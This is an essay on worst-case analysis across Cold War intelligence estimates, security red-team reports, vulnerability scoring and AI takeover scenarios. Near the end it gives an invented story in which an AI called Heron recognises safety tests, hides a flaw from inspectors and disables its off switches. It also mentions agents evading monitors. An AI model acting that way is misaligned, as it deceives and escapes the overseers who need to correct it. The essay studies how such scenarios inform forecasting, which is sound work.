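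The serious harm that could come from missing a threat is a good reason to act on a 5% chance, but it isn't evidence that the missiles exist. Analysts who raise the probability because of that harm are counting it twice. Garthoff writes that nobody directly raised the question of whether American policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That was for policymakers to decide, but analysts sometimes decided it for them by hedging.

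The insurance argument also assumes that the only harm from a false alarm is the money spent preparing for it. According to Garthoff, analysts almost never considered that the Soviet Union might be arming partly in response to the United States. If it was, American preparations for an imaginary threat could prompt more Soviet arming and help make the threat real.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

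American agencies pool their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, which record disagreements in footnotes. The table below draws on Garthoff's history; a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and two estimates from the U.S. Department of State, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

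| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| The 1959 estimate | 140–200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25, but about 50 according to the Air Force |
| Actual number | 4 |

The analysts had considered and rejected a worse case than their 1959 figures. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400–500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging America's bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, and all the agencies thought more than 200 missiles unlikely. The range they chose seemed moderate but was 35 to 50 times too high.

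The analysts went wrong partly because they had little direct evidence and worked from what they thought Soviet planners would need. They could calculate roughly how big a force the Soviet Union would have needed to deter an attack or strike first. But Soviet leaders had decided that their first ICBM was too cumbersome and were waiting for a better one.

Analysts had little evidence, and it was consistent with more than one explanation. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958–59. Garthoff reports that the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it.

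The Air Force would also have gained most from a large Soviet missile force, because it wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird say that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit, though they also think the services believed what they wrote. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so their low numbers suited them too. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also boasting about missiles he didn't have.

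Bird and Bird point out that analysts had to prove a negative. One photograph of a launch site could show that the Soviets had deployed missiles, but showing that they hadn't required photographs of every plausible site. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A year later, the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25, but even the bottom of that range was more than twice the real number, and the United States was in fact ahead.

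The Air Force's figures for later years were less absurd than they first appeared. In June 1961 it expected the Soviet Union to have up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviets did not reach until 1971.

### Team B

Analysts underestimated the Soviet Union too. In the early 1950s they missed a large part of its army, and from 1954 to 1957 they undercounted its medium bombers. In September 1962 they judged that it probably wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba, a month before a U-2 photographed them there. Later in the 1960s, after the missile gap scare, they underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would build.

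By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates were still too low. Its chairman asked President Ford for an experiment in "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. In 1976 three outside panels, together called Team B, examined the same data as the government's analysts. Two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives.

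According to the third panel's report, excerpted in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the panel's task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. A capable panel could probably have made a good case whether or not this was true, so such a case is only weak evidence, like a skilled writer's disaster story.

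The choice of panel members weakened the evidence further. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the panel represented only one segment of opinion, so its outcome was "predetermined". However, the senators supported outside criticism of the estimates in principle and thought the technical panels had contributed constructively. They also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders.

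In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He saw real value in worst-case analysis but didn't want the estimate to rely mainly on it. A president also needs the CIA director's best judgement of what is likely to happen.

Most later assessments of the panel on Soviet objectives have been harsh. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's verdict that virtually all the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong". The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it did. It found no evidence that the Soviets could detect American submarines by means other than sound, but suggested they might have secretly deployed such a system anyway. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), disputes the fear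 behind much of the report, that the Soviet Union would soon be able to win a nuclear war by striking first. He argues that even if it could in theory have destroyed America's land-based missiles, the outcome of an attack would have been so uncertain, and the other American forces so dangerous, that this ability would probably have had little political use.

The panel had defenders. Its leader, the historian Richard Pipes, replied to the critics in *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (Commentary, 1986). A senior official on the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the estimates, sent the article to all its officers as worth reading. Inside the CIA, an early draft review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to treat the report as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The best case for Team B is that a one-sided panel can expose assumptions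 that insiders no longer notice, as long as somebody else weighs both sides afterwards. That supports using the report as criticism but not as a forecast, because it predicted far too many bombers.

Hart complained that leaks from the exercise had encouraged a "worst case" view of the Soviet threat among the public, which people used to justify new weapons. From 1981 the Pentagon, which was asking Congress for more money, addressed the public directly in *Soviet Military Power*, a series of glossy booklets with maps, tables and paintings of Soviet weapons. The booklets described lasers at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, that might already be able to attack satellites. American visitors in 1989 found lasers far too weak to do this. A painting of a laser battle station makes the threat easier to imagine but can't show how unsure the analysts were.

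### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to building a nuclear weapon than Western analysts had thought. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Iraq then admitted to other programmes it had hidden. So analysts had good reason to distrust Iraq's denials in 2002.

In October 2002, American agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear judgment. After the US-led invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

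A Senate inquiry in 2004 blamed weak analysis, poor management, inadequate intelligence collection and "group think", rather than pressure from the Bush administration. It also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the doubts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a source is honest, a 60% chance that the factory an honest source describes makes weapons, and a 60% chance that those weapons are ready to use. The chance that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22%. But if each analyst treats the previous analyst's "probably" as certain, the last one will report that the weapons are probably ready.

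A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction was even harsher in 2005, calling the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof by looking for evidence that Iraq had no weapons instead of evidence that it did. During the missile gap, satellites eventually provided evidence that weapons were absent by photographing the suspected sites, but nobody could photograph every place where Iraq might have hidden a few barrels of chemicals.

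The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, questioned whether the analysts were the main problem. If poor methods explained everything, the assessments should have become less accurate soon after UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Instead, they became much more alarming in 2002, as the White House was making its case for war.

Britain had a similar failure, and its government wrote more openly for the public. In September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Lord Butler, who led the official review, said in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) that the government wanted a document it could use in its advocacy. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which normally writes neutral assessments for ministers, took responsibility for the text so that it would reflect the intelligence. But the committee's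 warnings about how little intelligence it had were left out of the dossier, so readers could think there was more and better evidence than there was. Because the committee had put its name to the dossier, people also gave the claims more weight than the evidence could support.

Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he concluded that memories of past underestimates had influenced the analysts too much. He was also surprised that nobody reconsidered the intelligence in early 2003, when inspectors were back in Iraq and finding very little. The Irish Times' *Blair unscathed despite 'flawed' intelligence* quotes the review's warning about "worst-case estimates, shorn of their caveats, becoming the 'prevailing wisdom'". War on the Rocks reports that Sir John Chilcot's later inquiry said the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

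Removing the caveats from a worst-case estimate turns a conditional statement into a statement of fact. "If Iraq kept everything it once had, it could still have these weapons" becomes "Iraq has these weapons". Whoever wrote the dossier's final version could produce the second sentence by shortening the first, without inventing anything.

The cost calculation also changes when the response is a war. If acting costs $40 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, then before acting a government should be at least 80% sure that the loss would otherwise happen. "Over insurance" is then a very expensive mistake, and analysts who lean towards the worst case are no longer being cautious.

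### Betts's objection

The political scientist Richard Betts warned in 1978 that worst-case analysis could not be a general cure for intelligence failures. Preparing for every possible attack costs too much, and a precautionary mobilisation can look to the other side like preparation for war. False alarms also make people less willing to respond the next time. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 when it feared an Egyptian attack, and none came. In October its leaders hesitated over similar signs, and Egypt and Syria took them by surprise.

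Betts also thought the most important failures began with leaders rather than analysts. Leaders often receive a correct warning and dismiss it, so a more frightening estimate may just be easier to dismiss. He had similar doubts about devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Colleagues who know the advocate is only doing a job can listen politely and carry on as before.

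People proposed devil's advocates again after Iraq. Davis and Persbo (2004), in *After the Butler Report*, argued that the British agencies and Downing Street had shown many symptoms of group think, and that sub-groups set up to criticise the main view might have helped. Team B had been an elaborate version of this idea. But a devil's advocate would have needed to argue that the threat was bigger than estimated in the Soviet case of the 1970s, and smaller in the Iraq case of 2002. An organisation that always appoints the same kind of critic therefore guards against errors in only one direction.

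### Saying how likely

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, found that his colleagues meant different things by the same phrase. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had been thinking of odds of about 65%. The colleagues who had agreed to the phrase gave him answers ranging from 20% to 80%. He then proposed attaching numbers to a few standard phrases, so that "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%, with some leeway either side. Many colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted the idea.

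Vague wording can do as much damage as a wrong estimate. *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote that phrase thought people would read it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Since 2007, US intelligence agencies have had a common standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version assigns probability ranges to phrases: "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. It also requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a 50% estimate about a secret factory that nobody has visited. One more report could change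 the factory estimate but not the coin estimate.

Analysts must also describe their sources, state their assumptions, and consider alternatives. The directive forbids them to shape their work for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". The senators who investigated Team B had similarly recommended that estimates be tailored to the needs "but not the views" of different policymakers. Analysts can still write a worst case under these rules, as long as readers can see that it is one.

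The rules leave room for error, since "unlikely" covers both 21% and 44%. *Value of Precision* tested such categories on forecasts from a large tournament. Replacing the forecasters' exact numbers with the broad ranges that intelligence agencies recommend consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because forecasts that come true don't lead to public inquiries. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined a more ordinary set of 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a numeric probability, and outside experts checked what had happened.

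The analysts forecast very accurately. In 94% of cases, they gave more than a 50% chance to an event that happened, or 50% or less to one that didn't. Their Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.074. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts may be cautious because they have to defend their work to several sceptical audiences. Such caution differs from leaning towards the worst case, but the two can overlap. On difficult questions, the analysts were most cautious when they gave probabilities below 50%, so events they judged unlikely happened even less often than they forecast. If the unlikely event was an attack, they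 overstated the threat.

Mandel and Barnes show that a simple correction would remove most of this error by moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. A 75% forecast becomes 90%, a 25% forecast becomes 10%, and a 10% forecast becomes zero. This improves the average score, but a government that should scatter its bombers whenever a threat's probability exceeds 2% cannot safely treat every 10% threat as impossible.

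The study covers one small unit, and some forecasts were too vague to score. About a fifth of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, though counting them as partly right raised the Brier score only to 0.090. The analysts put their numbers in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones, so policymakers saw the forecasts only in words. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored about 2,000 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words and again found that their accuracy was good but their confidence was too low.

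There is fairly good evidence that some remedies help. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about world events. Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability, worked in teams that shared information, were open-minded, or knew more about politics. But most of them were not intelligence analysts, and no decision about war depended on their answers. Structured techniques have a weaker record. In the experiment on unpacking, one such technique failed to protect analysts from its effects.

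It is harder to say whether agencies should replace written reports with a prediction market, in which analysts bet on events. One study found that a market inside the US intelligence community was more accurate than its reports. But the reports seldom gave numbers, so the analysts who read them had to guess what probabilities the writers had in mind. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a reply to that study, notes that these readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market, and that their guesses about the reports closely tracked their own opinions. The reports' low scores may therefore reflect the guessing as much as the reports themselves.

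## How do security red-team reports separate what is possible from what is likely?

American analysts could not test Soviet missiles, but a company can hire a red team to find out whether intruders could get into its computers.

The company and the red team first agree on which systems the team may enter, how long it has and what would count as success. A few people inside the company, often called trusted agents, know about the test and can pause it. The other defenders usually don't know, because the company wants to see whether they notice. The team may start as a stranger with an internet connection, or with a working account on an employee's computer. Testers call the second option "assume breach" because they assume the worst case, in which an intruder has already got past the outer defences.

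Red teams also choose how skilled an attacker to imitate. CISA (2024), the US agency that helps protect government networks and infrastructure such as water and power, describes a long, unannounced test of a federal agency in which its red team imitated a foreign state's hackers.

Afterwards the team writes a report that explains how serious each weakness is, gives evidence for it, such as a screenshot or a log entry, and recommends a way to fix it. A good report also lists the defences that worked, so that nobody removes them to save money.

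### An ordinary break-in

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a three-month test that an American infrastructure organisation requested. The team began with no inside knowledge. It emailed files to 13 employees, but the attempt failed because a security product the team didn't know about stopped the files from working. The team then found a back door on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security test. About two weeks after getting in through it, the team controlled the system that manages the organisation's Windows accounts. It later reached several sensitive business systems, but never found a way to take over the devices that run the physical equipment.

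Most of the failings were ordinary. The organisation ran outdated software, kept some passwords in readable files, and gave some accounts more power than they needed. Staff didn't read alerts that the team had set off. An alarm meant to sound when somebody created a powerful new account was switched off. When the team staged a fake ransomware attack on nine employees, two reported it, and another kept closing the program and went on working.

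Other defences held. The team failed to crack any of the 115 service account passwords it tried. Once the defenders knew about the back door, they spent several weeks removing the team's access, until it had a foothold on only four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would stop responding and only watch, so that the test could continue. The controllers of Millennium Challenge had restrained Red for a similar reason. But CISA's report describes how well the defenders were doing before they stopped, so a reader can tell which of the team's later successes depended on that decision.

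### Why managers need to see it happen

Security staff often report to managers who think their organization is safe. A manager who receives a list of 200 weaknesses can reply, like the museum trustee, that nobody would go to the trouble of exploiting them. That reply is harder to give when the red team has already obtained a copy of the manager's own email.

Before CISA's test, the organisation's security staff had warned management about the outdated software, and management had accepted the risk. The staff then set up a programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws, and one of them got in through that software. The break-in helped win management's support, and the organisation put a special firewall in front of the server. But the staff set the firewall to watch for attacks without blocking them, and the flaw remained. The back door that CISA's team found was probably left over from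 the same programme.

A successful test is strong evidence that a break-in is possible, since every step worked on a real network with real staff. But the red team's success rate, like the museum crew's 33%, is the chance of success if somebody tries, and it applies only to attackers as skilled as the team. Suppose the team gets into 8 out of 10 similar companies. If 5% of such companies face an equally skilled attacker in a given year, the chance that such an attacker breaks into a company that year is about 4%, and if 50% do, it is 40%. The manager can't tell from the test which figure is closer.

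Even the 8 out of 10 figure may not apply to companies in general. CISA tests organisations that ask for it, and these may be unusually worried or well run. It also rarely publishes the results. According to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), CISA released its first public advisory of this kind in 2023 and has released few since.

The latest report, from August 2026, compares two organisations. At a government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and the team reached sensitive systems and nobody responded. At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, but the defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

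After the water organisation's defenders noticed CISA's team, the team asked the trusted agents for the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, so that it could test the inner defences too. It then got into sensitive systems before the defenders caught it again near the network that runs the equipment. The blackout writer instead responded to such alert defenders by inventing a cleverer attacker. Because CISA states that its team was given access, a manager can conclude that the inner defences need work without concluding that intruders usually get that far. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, adds that each organisation also received its own detailed report.

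### Two scores for one flaw

Most companies have far more known vulnerabilities than they can fix at once. A public catalogue of software vulnerabilities grows by about 110 entries a day, according to *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026). Security staff use one score for how bad a vulnerability is and another for how likely attackers are to use it.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to use and how much damage an attacker could do with it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that someone will observe attackers using the flaw in the next 30 days. As CISO Plus' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* explains, EPSS does not measure severity. The two scores can differ widely, because attackers may ignore a flaw that is easy to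 use if they already have a better one.

Suppose a power company can fix only one of two flaws this month:

| | Control-room software | Staff web portal |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS) | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Chance of exploitation in 30 days (EPSS) | 0.1% | 30% |
| Cost to the company if attackers use it | $50 million | $1 million |
| Chance × cost | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Staff working from a list sorted by severity would start with the control room, but on these invented figures they should start with the portal. The last row is still too high for both flaws because EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, and this company may not be among the victims. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that less than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than a tenth of organisations.

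The same study found that attackers have used about 6% of all published vulnerabilities. Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* dates this figure to July 2024 and gives the number of exploited vulnerabilities as 13,807. Mertens used a similar figure, 5–7%, in April 2026. Empirical Security (2026), which released the newest version of EPSS, puts the share at about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The estimates may differ because the sources count attacks over different lengths of time. Empirical Security also reports that a random guess would score about 0.025 on its test of the model, which suggests that 2.5% is the share exploited in the test data rather than over a vulnerability's whole life. All of these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

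Proving that a published flaw is usable does not show that attackers are likely to use it, because they never touch many usable flaws. The word "exploited" is also imprecise. *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* calls "exploited in the wild" a relatively meaningless label, because a flaw that attackers use against one company today may not interest them tomorrow, or may not interest anyone attacking another company.

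EPSS is far from perfect, but its errors can be measured. On Empirical Security's test, where a perfect model would score 1, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514. Cyentia found that, with an older version, fixing every flaw with a score of at least 10% would cover 80% of the exploited flaws, and half of the flaws fixed would be ones attackers used. At those rates, if a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will use 50 of them, it would fix 80 flaws, including 40 of the 50 that attackers will use, and miss the other 10.

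### The Mossad and the stop sign

In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, criticizes his own field for imagining unrealistic attackers. He compares the threat model in a typical security paper to the script of a soap opera whose villains have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers". He jokes that in real life your enemy is either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or someone else. He says a good password and some caution with email will probably be enough against someone else, but nothing will stop the Mossad. He would like researchers to spend less time on remote-controlled pacemakers and more on helping people choose passwords they can remember.

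The joke's division is too neat. CISA's red teams imitate capable attackers, yet the one in the 2024 report used a back door and outdated software, and a decent password policy stopped it 115 times. Ordinary precautions can at least slow down a capable attacker, who will also use an easy way in if there is one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make a more careful version of the complaint about machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err, such as a picture of a cat changed slightly so that a classifier labels it a dog. Well over fifty papers used a standard set of rules, in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen picture and can make only very small changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would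 have to make their changes invisible. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for example, can crop the picture crudely to evade detection, since their viewers don't mind.

The most common example in the papers was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing sign anyway. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less accurately might make the car more dangerous.

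Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They argue that real attackers mostly fool machine-learning systems by simple means, rather than with the calculus the title refers to, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. They want threat models to include what an attack costs the attacker.

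The attacker in these papers often has both unrealistic abilities and unrealistic limits. In many of them, it knows everything about the model but is not allowed to put a bag over the sign. Takeover scenarios can have the same flaw. However capable an AI system is, a scenario is unrealistic if the system spends months outwitting an elaborate monitor when it could have used an account that somebody forgot to close.

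### Claims that nothing can refute

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation could refute the claim "if you don't do X, you are not secure". Although a break-in shows that a system is insecure, no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because a break-in may happen tomorrow. Herley had used a six-letter password at a big online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but even that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

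Replacing "will" with "can" doesn't help. "If you don't do X, a break-in can happen" means only that X would make a break-in impossible. A claim that a specific route exists is more informative, because someone can check the route. But a claim about what "a sufficiently motivated attacker" or "a sufficiently intelligent AI" could do has no clear test, because anyone can blame a failure on too little motivation or intelligence.

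New attacks add to the list of recommended precautions, and nothing removes them. Someone who follows the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts may have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley concludes that nobody is finding out whether the advice works, not that it is worthless.

If the designers of a defence wrongly assume that attackers can't do something, the first successful attack will correct them, but no observation will correct them if they wrongly assume that attackers can. A writer who exaggerates an attacker's abilities to satisfy a doubting reader is therefore making the kind of mistake that experience doesn't correct.

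Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference, then looking for that difference. EPSS forecasts can be tested this way because each covers only 30 days. Other claims are harder to test. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Similarly, if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of people for several years to see whether a precaution helps. A red team can partly avoid this problem by creating the rare condition on purpose. CISA's team did this by starting inside the water organisation's network, which let it test the defences there without waiting for a real intrusion.

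### When the attackers improve

Critics who want researchers to study today's attackers must answer the objection that a defence built for weak attackers will fail when attackers get better. This is partly why cryptographers assume an eavesdropper who reads every message. Old systems also take a long time to replace. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities published more than ten years ago. Mickens could cite this as evidence that attackers don't need to be brilliant, but it also means that a system installed this year may still be running in 2036, when it will face that year's attackers. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, but want them to favour situations that resemble real ones.

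If attackers improve quickly, AI is the most likely reason, but the evidence from the first half of 2026 is mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in that period. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. Only 126 of these have become published vulnerabilities, and attackers are known to have used one.

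Attackers seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in 2026. A company that takes 90 days to install a patch would have been in time for most of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, but too late for most in 2026. However, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month stayed at roughly 200, even though many more vulnerabilities are being published.

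These numbers don't show a surge in AI-assisted attacks, but they are poor evidence against one. They record who found a flaw with AI, and those people are often researchers who want it fixed. An attacker who used AI to break in through an old flaw wouldn't be counted among the 14. The 1.3% will also probably rise, because Cyentia found that half of the vulnerabilities that attackers eventually use take more than about 139 days to be attacked, and many of those from 2026 are newer than that. The reply to the critics is sound as an argument about planning, but showing that AI has already made ordinary defences obsolete would take better data.

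### No record of takeovers

A takeover scenario and a red-team report can both show that a path to harm exists, and both can mislead a reader who mistakes that path for a forecast. The red-team method of openly granting access would also work in AI research. A writer could state as an assumption that the system has escaped its monitoring and ask what happens next, without inventing extraordinary intelligence to explain the escape.

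AI companies have red teams too. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Like the findings of CISA's testers, these gaps are evidence about what is possible, in this case whether an agent could avoid the monitors if it tried. They don't show how often agents would try, which is harder to estimate than it is for burglars or hackers because the answer may change with each new model.

The comparison fails for likelihood. The people who built EPSS had data on thousands of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited and many more that they had ignored, and they can check their forecasts against new attacks every month. No AI has taken over, so nobody can train a model on past takeovers or find out whether a 2% forecast was too high. Researchers can count smaller incidents, such as agents evading a monitor. These counts help estimate how likely the early steps of a scenario are,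 but they are much less useful for the last steps, in which the system has to defeat everyone trying to stop it.

A company that underestimates hackers usually learns of its mistake from a break-in and survives to fix the fault. People who underestimated an AI capable of taking over might not get that chance. People who overestimated an AI would have the same problem as Herley's password advisers, because a year without an incident would not show that they were wrong.

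## How could alignment researchers keep advocacy apart from forecasting?

Events are unlikely to show in time whether a takeover scenario was right, so the writer has to help readers judge it in advance. Much of that help can go in the front matter, the few lines that introduce a story. Here is an invented takeover story that needs some:

> By 2032 an AI system called Heron does most of the research at the industry's most careful company. Inspectors read its logs every day. Heron passes every safety test for a year because it recognises the tests. Meanwhile it hides a flaw in a chip it is designing, and the inspectors miss the flaw. Governments buy the chip and run copies of Heron on it, in ports, banks and power stations. One night in March the copies use the flaw to disable their off switches. By morning they control the food, money and electricity of forty countries, and nobody can make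 them stop.

A writer at a small research group wants to reach officials who think inspectors would catch any dangerous AI. The writer introduces the scenario only with "This could happen within six years." An official can't tell from this whether the writer expects these events or merely thinks they are possible. The official may also conclude that inspectors are useless, which the writer doesn't believe.

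### State the purpose and the reader

The simplest practice is to say at the top what the story is for and who should read it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes its purpose clear by labelling Plan A a recommendation and the plan's later effects predictions.

The boundary between recommendation and prediction is harder to find inside the story. China's acceptance of the deal is part of adopting the plan, so it should count as a recommendation. But according to Astral Codex Ten, everyone outside America behaves naturally in the scenario, which would make China's acceptance a prediction. Séb Krier, a former UK government official, complained that scenarios blend descriptive, predictive and normative statements into one big story. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team rejected most of his criticisms but wrote of this one, "we do wish we could have done better here". They had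 written a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly for this reason, and they think the format makes some blurring unavoidable. Marking each major event in the margin as recommended or predicted would reduce the blurring.

Readers were also unsure who *AI 2040* was for. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of it was too strange to persuade anyone who spends the day on ordinary politics, and another guessed that politicians' staff would read it. When a reader asked who the AI Futures Project's blog was for, the project replied that its top priority was being correct, its second was explaining ideas clearly to a wide audience, and targeting powerful groups was "maybe third". A scenario's introduction could easily include a similar statement of priorities.

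Naming the intended reader takes only one line, but it may lose some goodwill, because officials may not like learning that someone wrote a story to change their minds about inspectors. But it does show other readers that the inspectors in the story are so diligent because the story is meant to persuade.

### Give the probability and the share of the risk

As with the museum's list of burglaries, the probability should cover all stories in which a brilliant AI defeats a careful company, not just Heron's exact events.

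Suppose the writer thinks there is a 10% chance that a brilliant AI turns on its developer by 2040, a 10% chance that this developer is as careful as Heron's, and a 30% chance that the AI takes over anyway. The probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Against a careless company, the same AI would take over 60% of the time. The writer also sees a 40% chance that a mediocre AI goes wrong instead. That AI would take over 10% of the time at a careless company and 1% of the time at a careful one. Routes the writer hasn't thought of add another 2.7 percentage points.

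| Percentage points of takeover risk by 2040 | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant AI | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Mediocre AI | 0.04 | 3.6 |

The total risk is about 12%, and stories like Heron's account for a fortieth of it. If every careless company became as careful as Heron's, with inspectors like the ones who fail in the story, the total would halve to about 6%.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, similarly estimates that the risk of an AI takeover depends on how much effort defenders make. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk at 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort.

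Numbers like these belong outside the story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post from October 2025, points out that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." *AI 2027* puts its figures in a panel beside the text. The main drawbacks of giving estimates are the work of making them and the risk that readers will trust them too much.

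### List the details that objections changed

In the first draft of the Heron story, nobody read the logs. An official said inspectors would catch such a system, so the writer added inspectors, then made Heron able to recognise tests, then gave it a flaw to hide in the chip. A reader who knows this won't assume the writer thinks chip inspection is the most urgent remedy.

When the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It disclosed that it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. Without that explanation, a reader might have taken the set as evidence that free models always lead to disaster.

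*AI 2027* would have benefited from a list of the details its authors didn't expect, whatever their reasons for including them. In its takeover ending, the AI kills nearly everyone. But in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said he thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He also recalled that they gave the particular goals they chose for their AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

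Expected objections can also lead writers to leave events out of a scenario. Lifland explained that if a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few of these events, but added that each one would have given critics more to attack.

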